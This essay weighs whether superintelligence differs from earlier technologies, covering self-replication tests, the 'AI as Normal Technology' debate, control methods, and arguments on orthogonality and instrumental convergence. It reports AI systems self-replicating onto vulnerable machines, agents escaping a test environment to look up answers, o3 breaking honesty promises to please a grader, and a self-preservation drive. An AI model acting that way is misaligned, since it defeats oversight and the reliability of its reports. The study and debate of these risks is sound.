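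Bostrom pointed out that once someone has built an artificial mind, another copy costs almost nothing apart from the hardware, and AI companies already run large numbers of copies. Self-replication is a stricter concept, which *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines as an AI agent deploying a complete working replica of itself, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), on other machines without human supervision. The British government's AI Security Institute tests the component skills separately, such as obtaining weights and computing resources.

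*AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI models copied themselves between computers that the researchers had deliberately made vulnerable. The GPT and Claude models installed another company's model because their own weights aren't public, so they did not strictly replicate themselves. Some researchers think self-replication gets too much attention. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* cites a 2025 paper arguing that a system's autonomy, objectives and access to tools matter far more than whether it can start another copy. This seems right, since copying a harmless program does not make it harmful.

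Speed adds to the effect of numbers. Vinge imagined a captive whose masters think a million times more slowly. The captive could do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds of their time.

Uuk and colleagues grade loss of control by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. "Deviation" is mild and easy to stop. "Bounded" loss of control is severe, but people can still end it. "Strict" loss of control is severe and persistent, and it is the irreversible failure that proponents have in mind. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) calls such outcomes one-way doors. Bostrom thought a superintelligence might cause one because it could defeat any attempt to stop it from achieving its main goal. No AI system has caused strict loss of control so far.

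### Five older cases

A nuclear chain reaction resembles an intelligence explosion because it also runs in generations. Each atom that splits releases neutrons that split other atoms. In a bomb, a generation takes about a hundred-millionth of a second, and the whole reaction is over in roughly a millionth of a second. In a power reactor, under 1% of the neutrons emerge seconds late, but they stretch the average generation to about a tenth of a second, which gives the control rods time to act. In this case at least, the ability to control a self-sustaining process depends on how long each generation takes.

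A nuclear chain reaction grows but does not improve, since the last atom splits no better than the first, and it stops when the fuel is spent or flies apart. It also can't respond to its operators' plans. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of articles that compare AI with nuclear technology, notes that AI is software rather than a physical material, and that private companies lead its development, whereas states controlled nuclear technology early on. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* notes that nuclear fission needs rare materials and complex plants, while AI models spread easily once someone releases their weights.

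A pathogen can copy itself, adapt and do irreversible harm, and smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated. But a pathogen does not plan. Vinge said that in natural selection the world acts as its own simulator, whereas people can run "what-ifs" in their heads, thousands of times faster. Bacteria become resistant to a drug only after people start using it. An opponent that could plan might prepare for a drug still in development.

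A computer worm copies itself at machine speed. In 2003, the Slammer worm initially doubled the number of computers it had infected every 8.5 seconds. A worm like Slammer follows fixed instructions, so it can't infect a machine whose owner has patched the flaw it exploits, and people can clean the infected machines. The boundary between worms and AI agents is now less clear. In 2026, cleverhans, a machine learning security group, described a prototype worm, tested on an isolated network, that relied on a language model's reasoning instead of fixed instructions.

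Corporations and states are the hardest cases for the claim that superintelligence would be unique. List argues that they really are agents, because social scientists can't explain their behaviour without treating them that way. For example, theorists often model the Cold War as a game between two rational players. Organisations also invent things and can do what no single member can.

Grace, writing for AI Impacts, objects to the whole case for AI risk by applying its standard argument to corporations. That argument holds that goal-directed systems with superhuman abilities and somewhat wrong goals would end up controlling the future. Companies have goals that differ from humanity's and seek power, yet few people conclude that they will destroy humanity. Anyone who thinks AI is different has to explain why and include the difference in the argument. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum,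 *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, argues that the fairer comparison is with the governments of the United States and China, which are much more powerful than any company. That comparison is less reassuring, because some twentieth-century governments killed millions of the people they ruled.

Bostrom argued that organisations are not superintelligences because they are too loosely integrated to count as intellects and do worse than individuals in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". The more important difference for control is that organisations consist of people, so every decision has to pass through human minds, which work at human speed. Employees can refuse orders or leak documents, and a company that wants more employees has to hire and train them. Regulators are also made up of people, so a company that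 outwits them does so with minds much like theirs.

Writers who see AI as a normal technology often compare it with electricity, a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads through most of the economy and changes it. Electricity even helps a little to improve itself, since electrically powered factories build better generators. But people do the inventing that electricity makes possible, and they can shut off a dangerous circuit by opening a switch.

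| Feature | Chain reaction | Pathogen | Computer worm | Corporation or state | Electricity | AI systems in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improves itself | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Invents other technologies | No | No | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Pursues goals | No | No | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Out-thinks its supervisors | No | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Copies itself and acts at machine speed | Speed only | Copying only | Yes | No | No | Partly |
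| Failure may be impossible to undo | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No | Not so far |

### Why the combination matters

Four of the six features have a full precedent in at least one older case, and self-improvement has several partial precedents. The sixth is the ability to out-think supervisors, and among the older cases only organisations come close to it. The claim that superintelligence would be unique therefore has to rest mainly on the combination of all six features.

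A technology can have a unique combination of features without that combination mattering much, since with enough effort someone could find one even for bicycles. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) claims that present-day AI is unique in both spreading widely and having destructive potential. Railways spread widely but had no destructive potential, and nuclear technology has great destructive potential but is relatively secure under government control.

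People can control each of the older cases because it lacks at least one of the six features that a superintelligence would combine. Reactor operators know that the reaction won't work around the control rods. Vaccine makers know that a virus doesn't prepare for next year's vaccine. A worm's victims can repair the flaw it uses, and a court can question a company's employees. People could not rely on any of these limits to control a superintelligence with all six features.

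The ability to out-think people matters most because people choose and maintain every method of control by reasoning about the thing they are controlling. If the system is better at that reasoning than its supervisors, they can't be sure which of their methods still work. A system that copied itself and pursued goals but couldn't out-think anyone would be like a versatile computer worm, a hard but familiar problem for security staff. A superintelligence that couldn't copy itself could still mislead the people around it. But a superintelligence without goals would have no reason to mislead them, so the claim that superintelligence is unlike any earlier technology depends on its having goals as well as out-thinking people.

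Some considerations weaken the claim. Checking work is often easier than doing it, and a person can follow a proof they could never have found. AI Impacts adds that "human level" keeps rising, because people also get better tools. An AI agent that made art would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist using the AI tools of late 2022. A commenter on the essay replied that if AI is better than people, two AI systems working together will beat a person working with one. The commenter is probably right about speed. But supervision depends mainly on whether people can trust the tools, and someone who can't judge a superintelligence's work may not be able to judge a tool's assessment of it either.

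### People and other animals

In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that the arrival of superhuman intelligence would take people into a regime as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals. In his 2005 talk, he considered fire, agriculture and the printing press as comparisons, but thought the closest was "perhaps" the rise of humankind among the animals.

The comparison with chimpanzees shows that a more capable species can decide the fate of another without hating it. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, but their survival now depends largely on human decisions about logging and farming that they know nothing about. The less capable side also can't list the dangers in advance, because it can't foresee things like rifles or land registries.

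Comparing superintelligence's power over humans to humans' power over chimpanzees is misleading about where human power comes from. A Stone Age genius as intelligent as anyone alive today would have had little more power than other animals, because she lacked the knowledge that later generations accumulated. If people dominate because they share discoveries, a single machine somewhat smarter than a person would not have the advantage over humanity that humanity has over chimpanzees. Grace allows that this may make little difference in the end, because AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and coordinating with one another. But they would also need money, legal rights and people willing to deal with them, and people could refuse them these things.

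Intelligence doesn't always bring control, even between species. Grace points out that elephants do not rule gnats, and that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. Neither example settles much, because elephants have no use for ruling gnats, and the gap between two people is tiny compared with the gap between a human and a mouse, which Chalmers used to define superintelligence. Grace anticipates the point about people and replies that human performance varies widely, at least in chess. Her examples show that an advantage in intelligence has to be large, or combined with other advantages, before it decides who is in control.

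Unlike animals, which had no part in making humans, people would build the first superintelligence. They could choose its aims, test early versions and decide what to connect it to. Vinge accepted this, writing that "we are the initiators" and that even the largest avalanche starts with small things, but he added that it may not be clear which nudge is the right one. People can also use language, so a superintelligence could explain itself to them, although its explanations would be useful only if they were honest. These differences make the comparison with animals a poor guide to how likely a loss of control is, though it is a good guide to what one might be like.

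### Explosion without uniqueness, and the reverse

The singularity hypothesis is about how fast machine intelligence would grow, and it supports only some of the six features. It includes self-improvement by definition. It makes invention and out-thinking humans likely only if other abilities grow along with the one that explodes. AI can already be copied because it is software, so that feature does not depend on an explosion, and the hypothesis does not cover goals.

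An intelligence explosion could conceivably occur in a system without goals. For example, a program might design a better version of itself whenever someone presses a button, and otherwise do nothing. If each version were 10% better than the last, a hundredfold improvement would take 49 presses, and all the motivation would come from the people pressing the button. Goals could even hinder an explosion, as with Good's selfish machine, which might not want a successor.

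Superintelligence would be extremely dangerous in the wrong hands. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an intelligence explosion could give one state a decisive advantage over its rivals. Some analysts it cites fear that AI could make an enemy's nuclear deterrent useless by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers, though others are less worried. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that the destructive power of the world's explosives grew ten-thousandfold between 1925 and the 1980s, and predicts that an explosion in technology will bring new weapons. *ASI existential risk*, the text of a talk, argues that this power is the fundamental danger, and that people are wrong to dismiss the whole risk because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible.

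This danger is real, but of an old kind. As with nuclear weapons, it comes from the people who hold a powerful instrument, and it does not require the instrument to resist them. An intelligence explosion without goals would therefore produce an unusually powerful technology that lacked the feature on which the claim of uniqueness most depends.

AI might not remain a tool that people operate for long. AI Impacts lists reasons why agents could do better than people using tools. For example, an agent can fit every step of a task to the final aim, and it loses no time passing work back and forth. The advantage may be small for large, important decisions, where a short delay matters little. Still, a company whose rivals had removed the human operator would have a strong motive to do the same.

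A goal-pursuing superintelligence could also arrive slowly. If researchers improved AI by a steady few percent a year and reached superintelligence after sixty years, the system could still have goals, copy itself and out-think its supervisors, and a failure might still be impossible to undo. AI Impacts describes a gradual route to losing control, in which AI systems slowly accumulate power and resources because they are better than people at getting them. Evidence against an intelligence explosion would therefore not refute the claim that superintelligence would be unlike earlier technologies.

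A slow path would give people decades of experience with systems somewhat less capable than the final one, and most early failures would probably be small enough to correct. Ord explains that on a fast path, larger jumps between successive models would leave society no chance to learn from the harm done by systems of intermediate power. A single AI system with the wrong aims could deliberately corrupt all its successors. The lead over a rival a few months behind would also widen, so a supervisor's tools could fall further behind the system they were supposed to check.

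Anthropic has described a similar danger that doesn't involve deliberate corruption. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's scenario of full self-improvement, rare cases of misalignment compound over successive systems, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them." An intelligence explosion therefore makes irreversible failure more likely, though a failure could be irreversible without one.

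Even if a system has goals and improves quickly, it might not be unique among technologies. Conitzer considered it possible that an intelligence explosion would be confined to areas such as programming and mathematics. The system's ability to persuade people or anticipate their plans might then hardly improve, leaving it far better than its supervisors at writing and breaking software but no better at strategy. It could do great damage to computer networks, but people might still be able to contain it by disconnecting machines and limiting what it could reach. That would depend on how much of their supervision ran on software it could break.

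## The view that AI is a technology like others

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that AI is a technology like earlier ones. They present this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to transform the economy on a similar scale. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species that acts on its own and may become superintelligent.

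Narayanan and Kapoor describe today's AI as a tool, predict that it will remain one for as far ahead as anyone can usefully plan, and argue that people should treat it as a tool they can and should control. They offer this as a worldview and a median forecast, without claiming certainty, and they exclude military AI. In a 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, now also called AI as Normal Technology, they add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong.

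### Why the effects take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor separate inventing a method, such as the large language model, from building products with it, and both from the slower process in which people and organisations learn to use the products. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to machine learning researchers in July, Narayanan split that last process in two:

| Stage | Electricity | AI in software |
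|---|---|---|
| Methods | Principles of electromagnetism | Language models |
| Products | Electrical appliances | Coding agents |
| Early adoption | Factories swap steam power for electric power | Programmers try the agents and learn which ways of using them work |
| Adaptation | Factories reorganise around the assembly line | Perhaps software made for each person or team |

Adaptation is the slowest stage. Factory owners who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else gained little. They gained a lot once they realised that electricity could reach machines anywhere in the building and rearranged their factories to suit. This also required new ways of hiring, training and managing workers. The adaptation took about 40 years. Narayanan thinks that this stage has hardly begun for AI, even in software.

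Adoption is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict how individuals will behave, such as which defendants will reoffend. Most still relied on simple statistical techniques that are decades old. A more complex system, a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which cannot help predict sepsis before anyone has noticed it.

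Learning by trial and error also takes longer in the real world. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed people within hours. Self-driving cars improved in a similar loop, as better driving allowed more testing, which improved the driving further. This took over two decades because each round had to be safe. Medical treatments need trials with thousands of patients, which often take 10 to 15 years.

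The essay says little about recursive self-improvement because Narayanan and Kapoor think the main obstacles to an AI system's power lie outside the system, however much it improves its own design. They also think these obstacles give governments and organisations many chances to intervene, since benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when a laboratory develops it.

### Power instead of intelligence

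Chalmers defined superintelligence by a scale that runs from mice to people and beyond. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that intelligence can be measured on a single scale, and say that power, the ability to change one's environment, matters instead. Human biology has hardly changed, so people today owe their power to knowledge and tools, as Grace's comparison of the Stone Age genius with the average American illustrates.

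If AI is another of these tools, better AI makes the people who use it more capable too. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare AI acting alone with people working with AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI alone is more intelligent. They make an exception for tasks that depend on speed, such as chess, where a person can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they think such tasks are rare. In many other tasks, chance sets a limit that skilled people have nearly reached. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting events such as elections, or trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

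In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critic replies that this comparison necessarily favours people, because it credits every improvement in AI to the person using it. The world chess champion Garry Kasparov, after losing to the computer Deep Blue, maintained until at least 2017 that a person with a computer beats the strongest computer alone, but by the critic's account the person had contributed nothing since about 2013. Accuracy in predicting the shapes of proteins had stalled at around 40% until the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%, so speed was not what held people back there either. The critic thinks that events have refuted the predictions about forecasting and persuasion, or soon will.

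The critic is right that choosing a unit of comparison can't settle whether a person adds anything to an AI system. That is a question of fact, and the answer can differ between fields and change from year to year. Much of the essay's case for control depends on people continuing to add something.

### Control by ordinary means

Narayanan and Kapoor think the debate about control concentrates on two extremes. One is alignment, which leaves safety decisions to the AI system itself. The other is to have a person approve every action, which wastes most of the benefit of automation and tends to turn the person into a rubber stamp. Engineers have many methods in between:

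- Audits check a system before release and at intervals afterwards.
- Monitoring alerts a person when the system departs from expected behaviour.
- Fail-safes put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and circuit breakers halt it when it crosses a set threshold.
- The principle of least privilege gives a system only the access its task requires.
- Reversible actions let people undo what the system has done.

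None of these requires a scientific breakthrough. Simpler and more reliable AI systems can also monitor more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a large part of people's jobs, much as factory workers came to run machines instead of lifting by hand.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that businesses will mostly want to control their AI systems, because a badly controlled system makes too many errors to be profitable. Its example is self-driving cars. Waymo, the most cautious of the companies it compares, did best, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its unit. As a counterexample, it cites social media companies, which neglected safety and prospered because it is hard to trace a social harm to a particular product. A laboratory racing its rivals to automate its own research looks more like the social media case, since outsiders can see little of what goes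 wrong inside it.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that misaligned aims would show up early, because an organisation gives a system important decisions only after it has done well with unimportant ones. In their example, a robot told to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paper clips, and its owners would shut it down long before it could turn the world into paper clips. A deceptive system could still pass every test and misbehave later. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they call it an engineering problem and point out that AI also helps to detect it and that people can inspect a model's internals.

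This reasoning is sound for systems about as capable as the people checking them. Narayanan and Kapoor write that control is much more tractable if AI is not meaningfully more capable than people with AI assistance, but their critics mostly reject that condition. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement from November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the writers of the *AI 2027* scenario agreed that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They disagreed about what happens later, as the *AI 2027* writers expect the other controls to fail when AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

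### Resilience against non-proliferation

Non-proliferation means limiting how many people or organisations can obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning the publication of a model's weights. Resilience means improving society's ability to absorb harm from any source. For example, criminals can use AI to write deceptive emails. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from fraud, so training it to refuse would either block honest users or fail to stop the criminals. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work against both AI-written and human-written fraud.

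Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons for preferring resilience to limits on who can build capable models. The knowledge needed to build such models is already widespread and rich states can easily afford to build them, so enforcing limits would take unprecedented international cooperation, and increasingly harsh measures as training gets cheaper. If only a few companies supply models, a flaw in one can affect many people at once, as when worms spread through computers running Windows in the 2000s. If the limits fail even once, for instance because someone steals a model's weights, society will be poorly protected because it neglected its other defences.

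Drastic measures would also do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology, because the main dangers would then come from people using AI for their own ends. These dangers include inequality, surveillance and the concentration of power. Restricting AI to a few approved companies would concentrate power further. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that publishing model weights spreads power if AI is normal but could release something uncontrollable if it is not. They therefore sort their proposals by how much each depends on AI being normal. Funding research, requiring transparency, protecting whistleblowers and building early warning systems would help in either case. Only open models, strong competition and having many regulators depend on AI being normal, and they recommend pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course.

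Unlike many people worried about superintelligence, they don't try to settle the dilemma by estimating the probability of catastrophe. Insurers can price car accidents because there have been many of them, but there is no similar record for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. These are fair reasons to distrust precise numbers, but they don't show that the danger is small, and a government still has to act on some view of how likely it is.

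In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, the pair argue that restrictions would delay the spread of powerful AI only briefly, because rivals can match the best models within months. They also recall that the US government once treated encryption software as a weapon and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer for releasing it. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. But the pair concede that resilience is currently poor, because schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are badly defended and the US government is not good at the patient work of defending them.

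A delay of a few months may be more useful than this suggests. When Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026 and gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair their software, it both limited access and built resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor call such efforts important but insufficient. Limiting access competes with building resilience when the restriction becomes permanent, but a short delay can make resilience possible.

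### What slow adoption leaves open

The essay draws a conclusion about what kind of technology AI is from how slowly society adopts it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology they are adopting. Electricity took 40 years to change factories. A technology that could do a factory owner's thinking might spread just as slowly and still be unlike electricity. Past predictions of upheaval were often wrong, but that isn't enough to refute the next one, because a new change could be bigger than those before it. This objection seems correct, though it doesn't affect the forecast about jobs, which *AI is Not Normal Technology* largely accepts for the years up to 2035.

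The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, divides the essay at the same point. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, he agrees with them about jobs but not about risk, because he thinks AI develops abilities that its makers do not foresee. They had already said in their guide that the essay's two halves rest on largely different arguments, so his position is coherent.

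In their May essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that attackers can do damage without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. An AI system can also do damage while its makers are still testing it. The political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, describes an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. AI agents that were supposed to solve problems inside a closed test environment worked together to break out and search the internet for the answers. Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur and lecturer at Stanford, was unimpressed, and put human extinction by AI on a par with an alien landing. A defender of the view that AI is a normal technology could add that a closed test environment is an ordinary control, which engineers can repair after it fails. But nobody had yet given these agents a job in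 the economy, so slow adoption offered no protection.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and to emerge capable enough to make the limits Narayanan and Kapoor list irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a laboratory can't speed up clinical trials or learn what a profession has never written down. But a much more capable system might find ways to need fewer trials, and it could do great damage without completing any. These external obstacles are therefore better evidence that AI's benefits will come slowly than that its dangers will.

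Narayanan and Kapoor have moved some way towards their critics. In a footnote to their 2025 guide, they admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Narayanan went further in a note from September 2026. He still doubted that automating every task in a job would cause a sudden break, because people would do the work that falls between tasks and that nobody can specify. He argued that this human bottleneck also keeps people in control, and that it could fail in a fully closed loop. He suggested regulating such loops directly, which he thought a better target than the amount of computing power a developer uses. Such a rule would govern how companies develop AI, whereas in their essay Narayanan and Kapoor mostly wanted regulators to concentrate on how people use it.

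### The evidence from 2026

The economic figures so far support the view that AI is a normal technology. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. This increase comes from spending on AI, not from using it. He called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

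Scientists report bigger time savings. Codreanu and colleagues (September 2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists for *AI in Science: Early Insights*. On average, the scientists said that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week, about a sixth of a 40-hour week. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and only about 25% said it had shrunk. This suggests that testing has become a bottleneck, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

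The same survey also shows how quickly AI use can change. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay relied on a study from August 2024, in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for so few hours that it raised labour productivity by only 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Two years later, nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. The two studies don't measure the same thing, since scientists are not typical workers and people are poor judges of the time they save, but the gap between them is still large.

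OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026. ChatGPT had 100 million in 2023, according to Tech.eu. Narayanan and Kapoor respond to such figures by arguing that having access to a product is not the same as changing how one works. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length, under 1% of users chose them on a given day. The argument was good in 2025 but is weaker for people who use AI daily in their work, though it still applies to most of the 1.2 billion.

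Software development is the best test of their account, because it adopted AI first. In his keynote, Narayanan estimated that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's job, and that the rest was deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If AI did that third instantly, the whole job would be done 1.5 times as fast. By September, he noted, many companies had AI writing almost all their code, but they were releasing software only moderately faster. His team also measured how consistently AI agents perform. Over about two years of new models, accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

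The methods themselves, however, are progressing. In November, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis while working with Claude. The same month, OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, November 2026). One solution is a new kind of algorithm for linear programming, a technique that businesses use for tasks such as scheduling.

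These results don't contradict the essay, which allows methods to improve at any speed. Someone still has to turn the new algorithm into software and find out whether it beats what companies already use. But the results do weaken two of the pair's narrower claims. In July, Narayanan thought that language models seemed nowhere near the great moments of human insight. In the Asterisk statement, both camps expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Answers are easiest to check in mathematics, so Narayanan can still argue that the models will lag in fields without such checks. Narayanan and Kapoor's own two case studies, listed in their *At a glance*, found in August that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research.

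### What would tell the two views apart

GDP and user numbers cannot yet show which view is right, because both sides expect roughly the same figures at this stage. In their joint statement, they agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that learn, adapt and cooperate at least as well as the best people. They also agreed that the normal view will have failed if anyone builds and deploys such systems within a decade, but by then it would be late to start preparing.

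An earlier sign would be that people no longer improve on what an AI system does alone, as happened in chess. Researchers could test for this by giving the same difficult tasks to an AI system alone and to skilled people using that system, and repeating the comparison with each new model. The tasks would have to be ones that can't be checked automatically, such as forecasting elections or choosing which research to pursue. If the people using the system lost their advantage in one field after another, the claim that AI merely extends human power would be false, and the case for ordinary controls would lose its main support.

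The most informative test would be a laboratory that let AI run its research without people. Narayanan expects such a system to get faster, cheaper and better at tasks with checkable answers, but not to gain judgement or creativity, because these are hard to test and much of the necessary knowledge exists only outside the laboratory. The AI Futures Project expects it to improve at nearly everything. If several generations of successors improved in judgement without new help from people or new data from the outside world, that would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim about external bottlenecks. If the gains stayed within checkable tasks, that would be strong evidence against the prediction of a general superintelligence.

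That test may come soon. In its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. If the AI Futures Project is right, the test would be dangerous, and a company could run it without telling anyone. Both sides have said that a secret intelligence explosion could be catastrophic, and both want governments to watch for one. To do that, governments would need companies to report what their AI systems do in research long before they sell the results.

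## Why proponents conclude that control must come first

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to control AI the way they have controlled other technologies, by finding out what goes wrong and fixing it. The argument that this would fail with superintelligence has four premises:

1. Intelligence does not guarantee good aims.
2. Many different aims would give a system reason to gain resources and to keep people from stopping it.
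3. A system that out-thinks its supervisors could succeed in this.
4. A fast intelligence explosion would leave people little time to notice the problem and repair it.

If all four premises are true, people might never be able to correct the first serious failure, so control has to work before a superintelligence exists. The premises don't have to be certain for the argument to matter. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about 24%. Most people would prepare for a disaster with much lower odds.

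### Whether intelligence brings good aims

Chalmers presents the relation between intelligence and values as a dispute between the eighteenth-century philosophers David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume held that reason does not settle what anyone ultimately values, so a perfectly rational system could have any values. Kant held that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence goes together with rationality, an intelligence explosion would also produce a morality explosion.

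Chalmers leaned towards Hume without being certain. He also noted that if Kant is right, AI could be harder to control, because a very intelligent system might reject the values its makers gave it as irrational. An essay on the Oxford University Press blog (2015) raises a related possibility, that superintelligences might discover a God or a cosmic purpose and abandon their earlier aims for it. Even a system with the correct values might not be friendly to people, since nobody knows whether those values would put people first.

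Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave Hume's side its best-known form, the orthogonality thesis. It holds that a system could have almost any final goal, meaning one it pursues for its own sake, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. A superintelligence could, for example, care only about calculating the digits of pi. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be perfectly skilled at planning to satisfy it.

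The thesis could therefore be true even if Kant was right about rationality. Bostrom adds that it could also be true if Hume was wrong about motivation. Some moral beliefs may motivate anyone who holds them, but a strong enough desire could override them, or a highly intelligent system might never form them.

The orthogonality thesis is convincing as a claim about what is possible. Bostrom notes that it doesn't cover how easy it would be to build a system with any particular combination of intelligence and goals. He guessed that a system that cared only about pi would be easier to make than one that valued human welfare. That guess looks weaker now that developers train their systems on much of what people have written.

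Thorstad (2026) emphasizes this change in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligence that, when told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad proposed this to GPT-4o, by then far from the best model available, and it refused on moral grounds. He accepts that training can produce somewhat wrong aims, but thinks dramatic errors become less likely as systems learn more about what people mean.

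A good answer to a moral question shows that a system knows what people value, but not how it will act. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) devised a way to study conduct. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores what a model does. Whenever the grader rewards the behaviour developers intend, a model that tries to do what they intend behaves the same as one that tries to please the grader. To tell them apart, the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what the model believed about the grader.

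Researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty, and the other described the reverse. Each copy was then given a coding task where it had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to finish the job. The researchers repeated this with an earlier and a later version of OpenAI's o3 model, both from a training run that included no safety training.

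| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was honest 91% of the time when it believed that honesty would score well. Rewarding honesty therefore works only while the system expects to be graded and the grader can tell honest work from work that merely looks honest. Supervisors of a superintelligence might not be able to tell the difference. Højmark and colleagues also doubt that more varied training would solve the problem, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants scores as well as one with the right aims.

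These versions of o3 had not had the safety training that models normally get before release, so the experiment can't show how much of the pattern would remain after it. It does show that ordinary training for ability can produce an aim nobody chose, and that the aim can grow stronger as training continues. This is enough to support the premise, which is only that good aims don't automatically come with intelligence.

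### Why harmless goals might lead to power-seeking

Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even AI systems with harmless goals would need careful design. He thought sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have "drives", tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. The standard illustration, in Self-Aware Systems' *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. The robot would win no games if someone switched it off, so it has a reason to stay on even though nobody gave it a desire to survive.

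Bostrom uses the term instrumental convergence for the idea that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent systems are likely to pursue them. His list includes survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, and acquiring better technology and more resources. Even a modest final goal may not limit the resources a system seeks. Suppose a system's only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using more resources to recheck the count, because each check would slightly raise the probability that it had succeeded. It would continue as long as checking sacrificed nothing it valued.

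In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) describe the danger as indifference rather than hostility. Human life depends on energy and materials that a system might find other uses for.

Thorstad objects that instrumental convergence conflates several claims. It may be true that power would help a system reach its goals, but it doesn't follow that the system will seek power, let alone enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, yet he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A system with slightly wrong aims, such as valuing green tea too much, might be just as restrained. The argument works only if systems care very little about what happens to people, or care about something else so much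 that it outweighs everything else.

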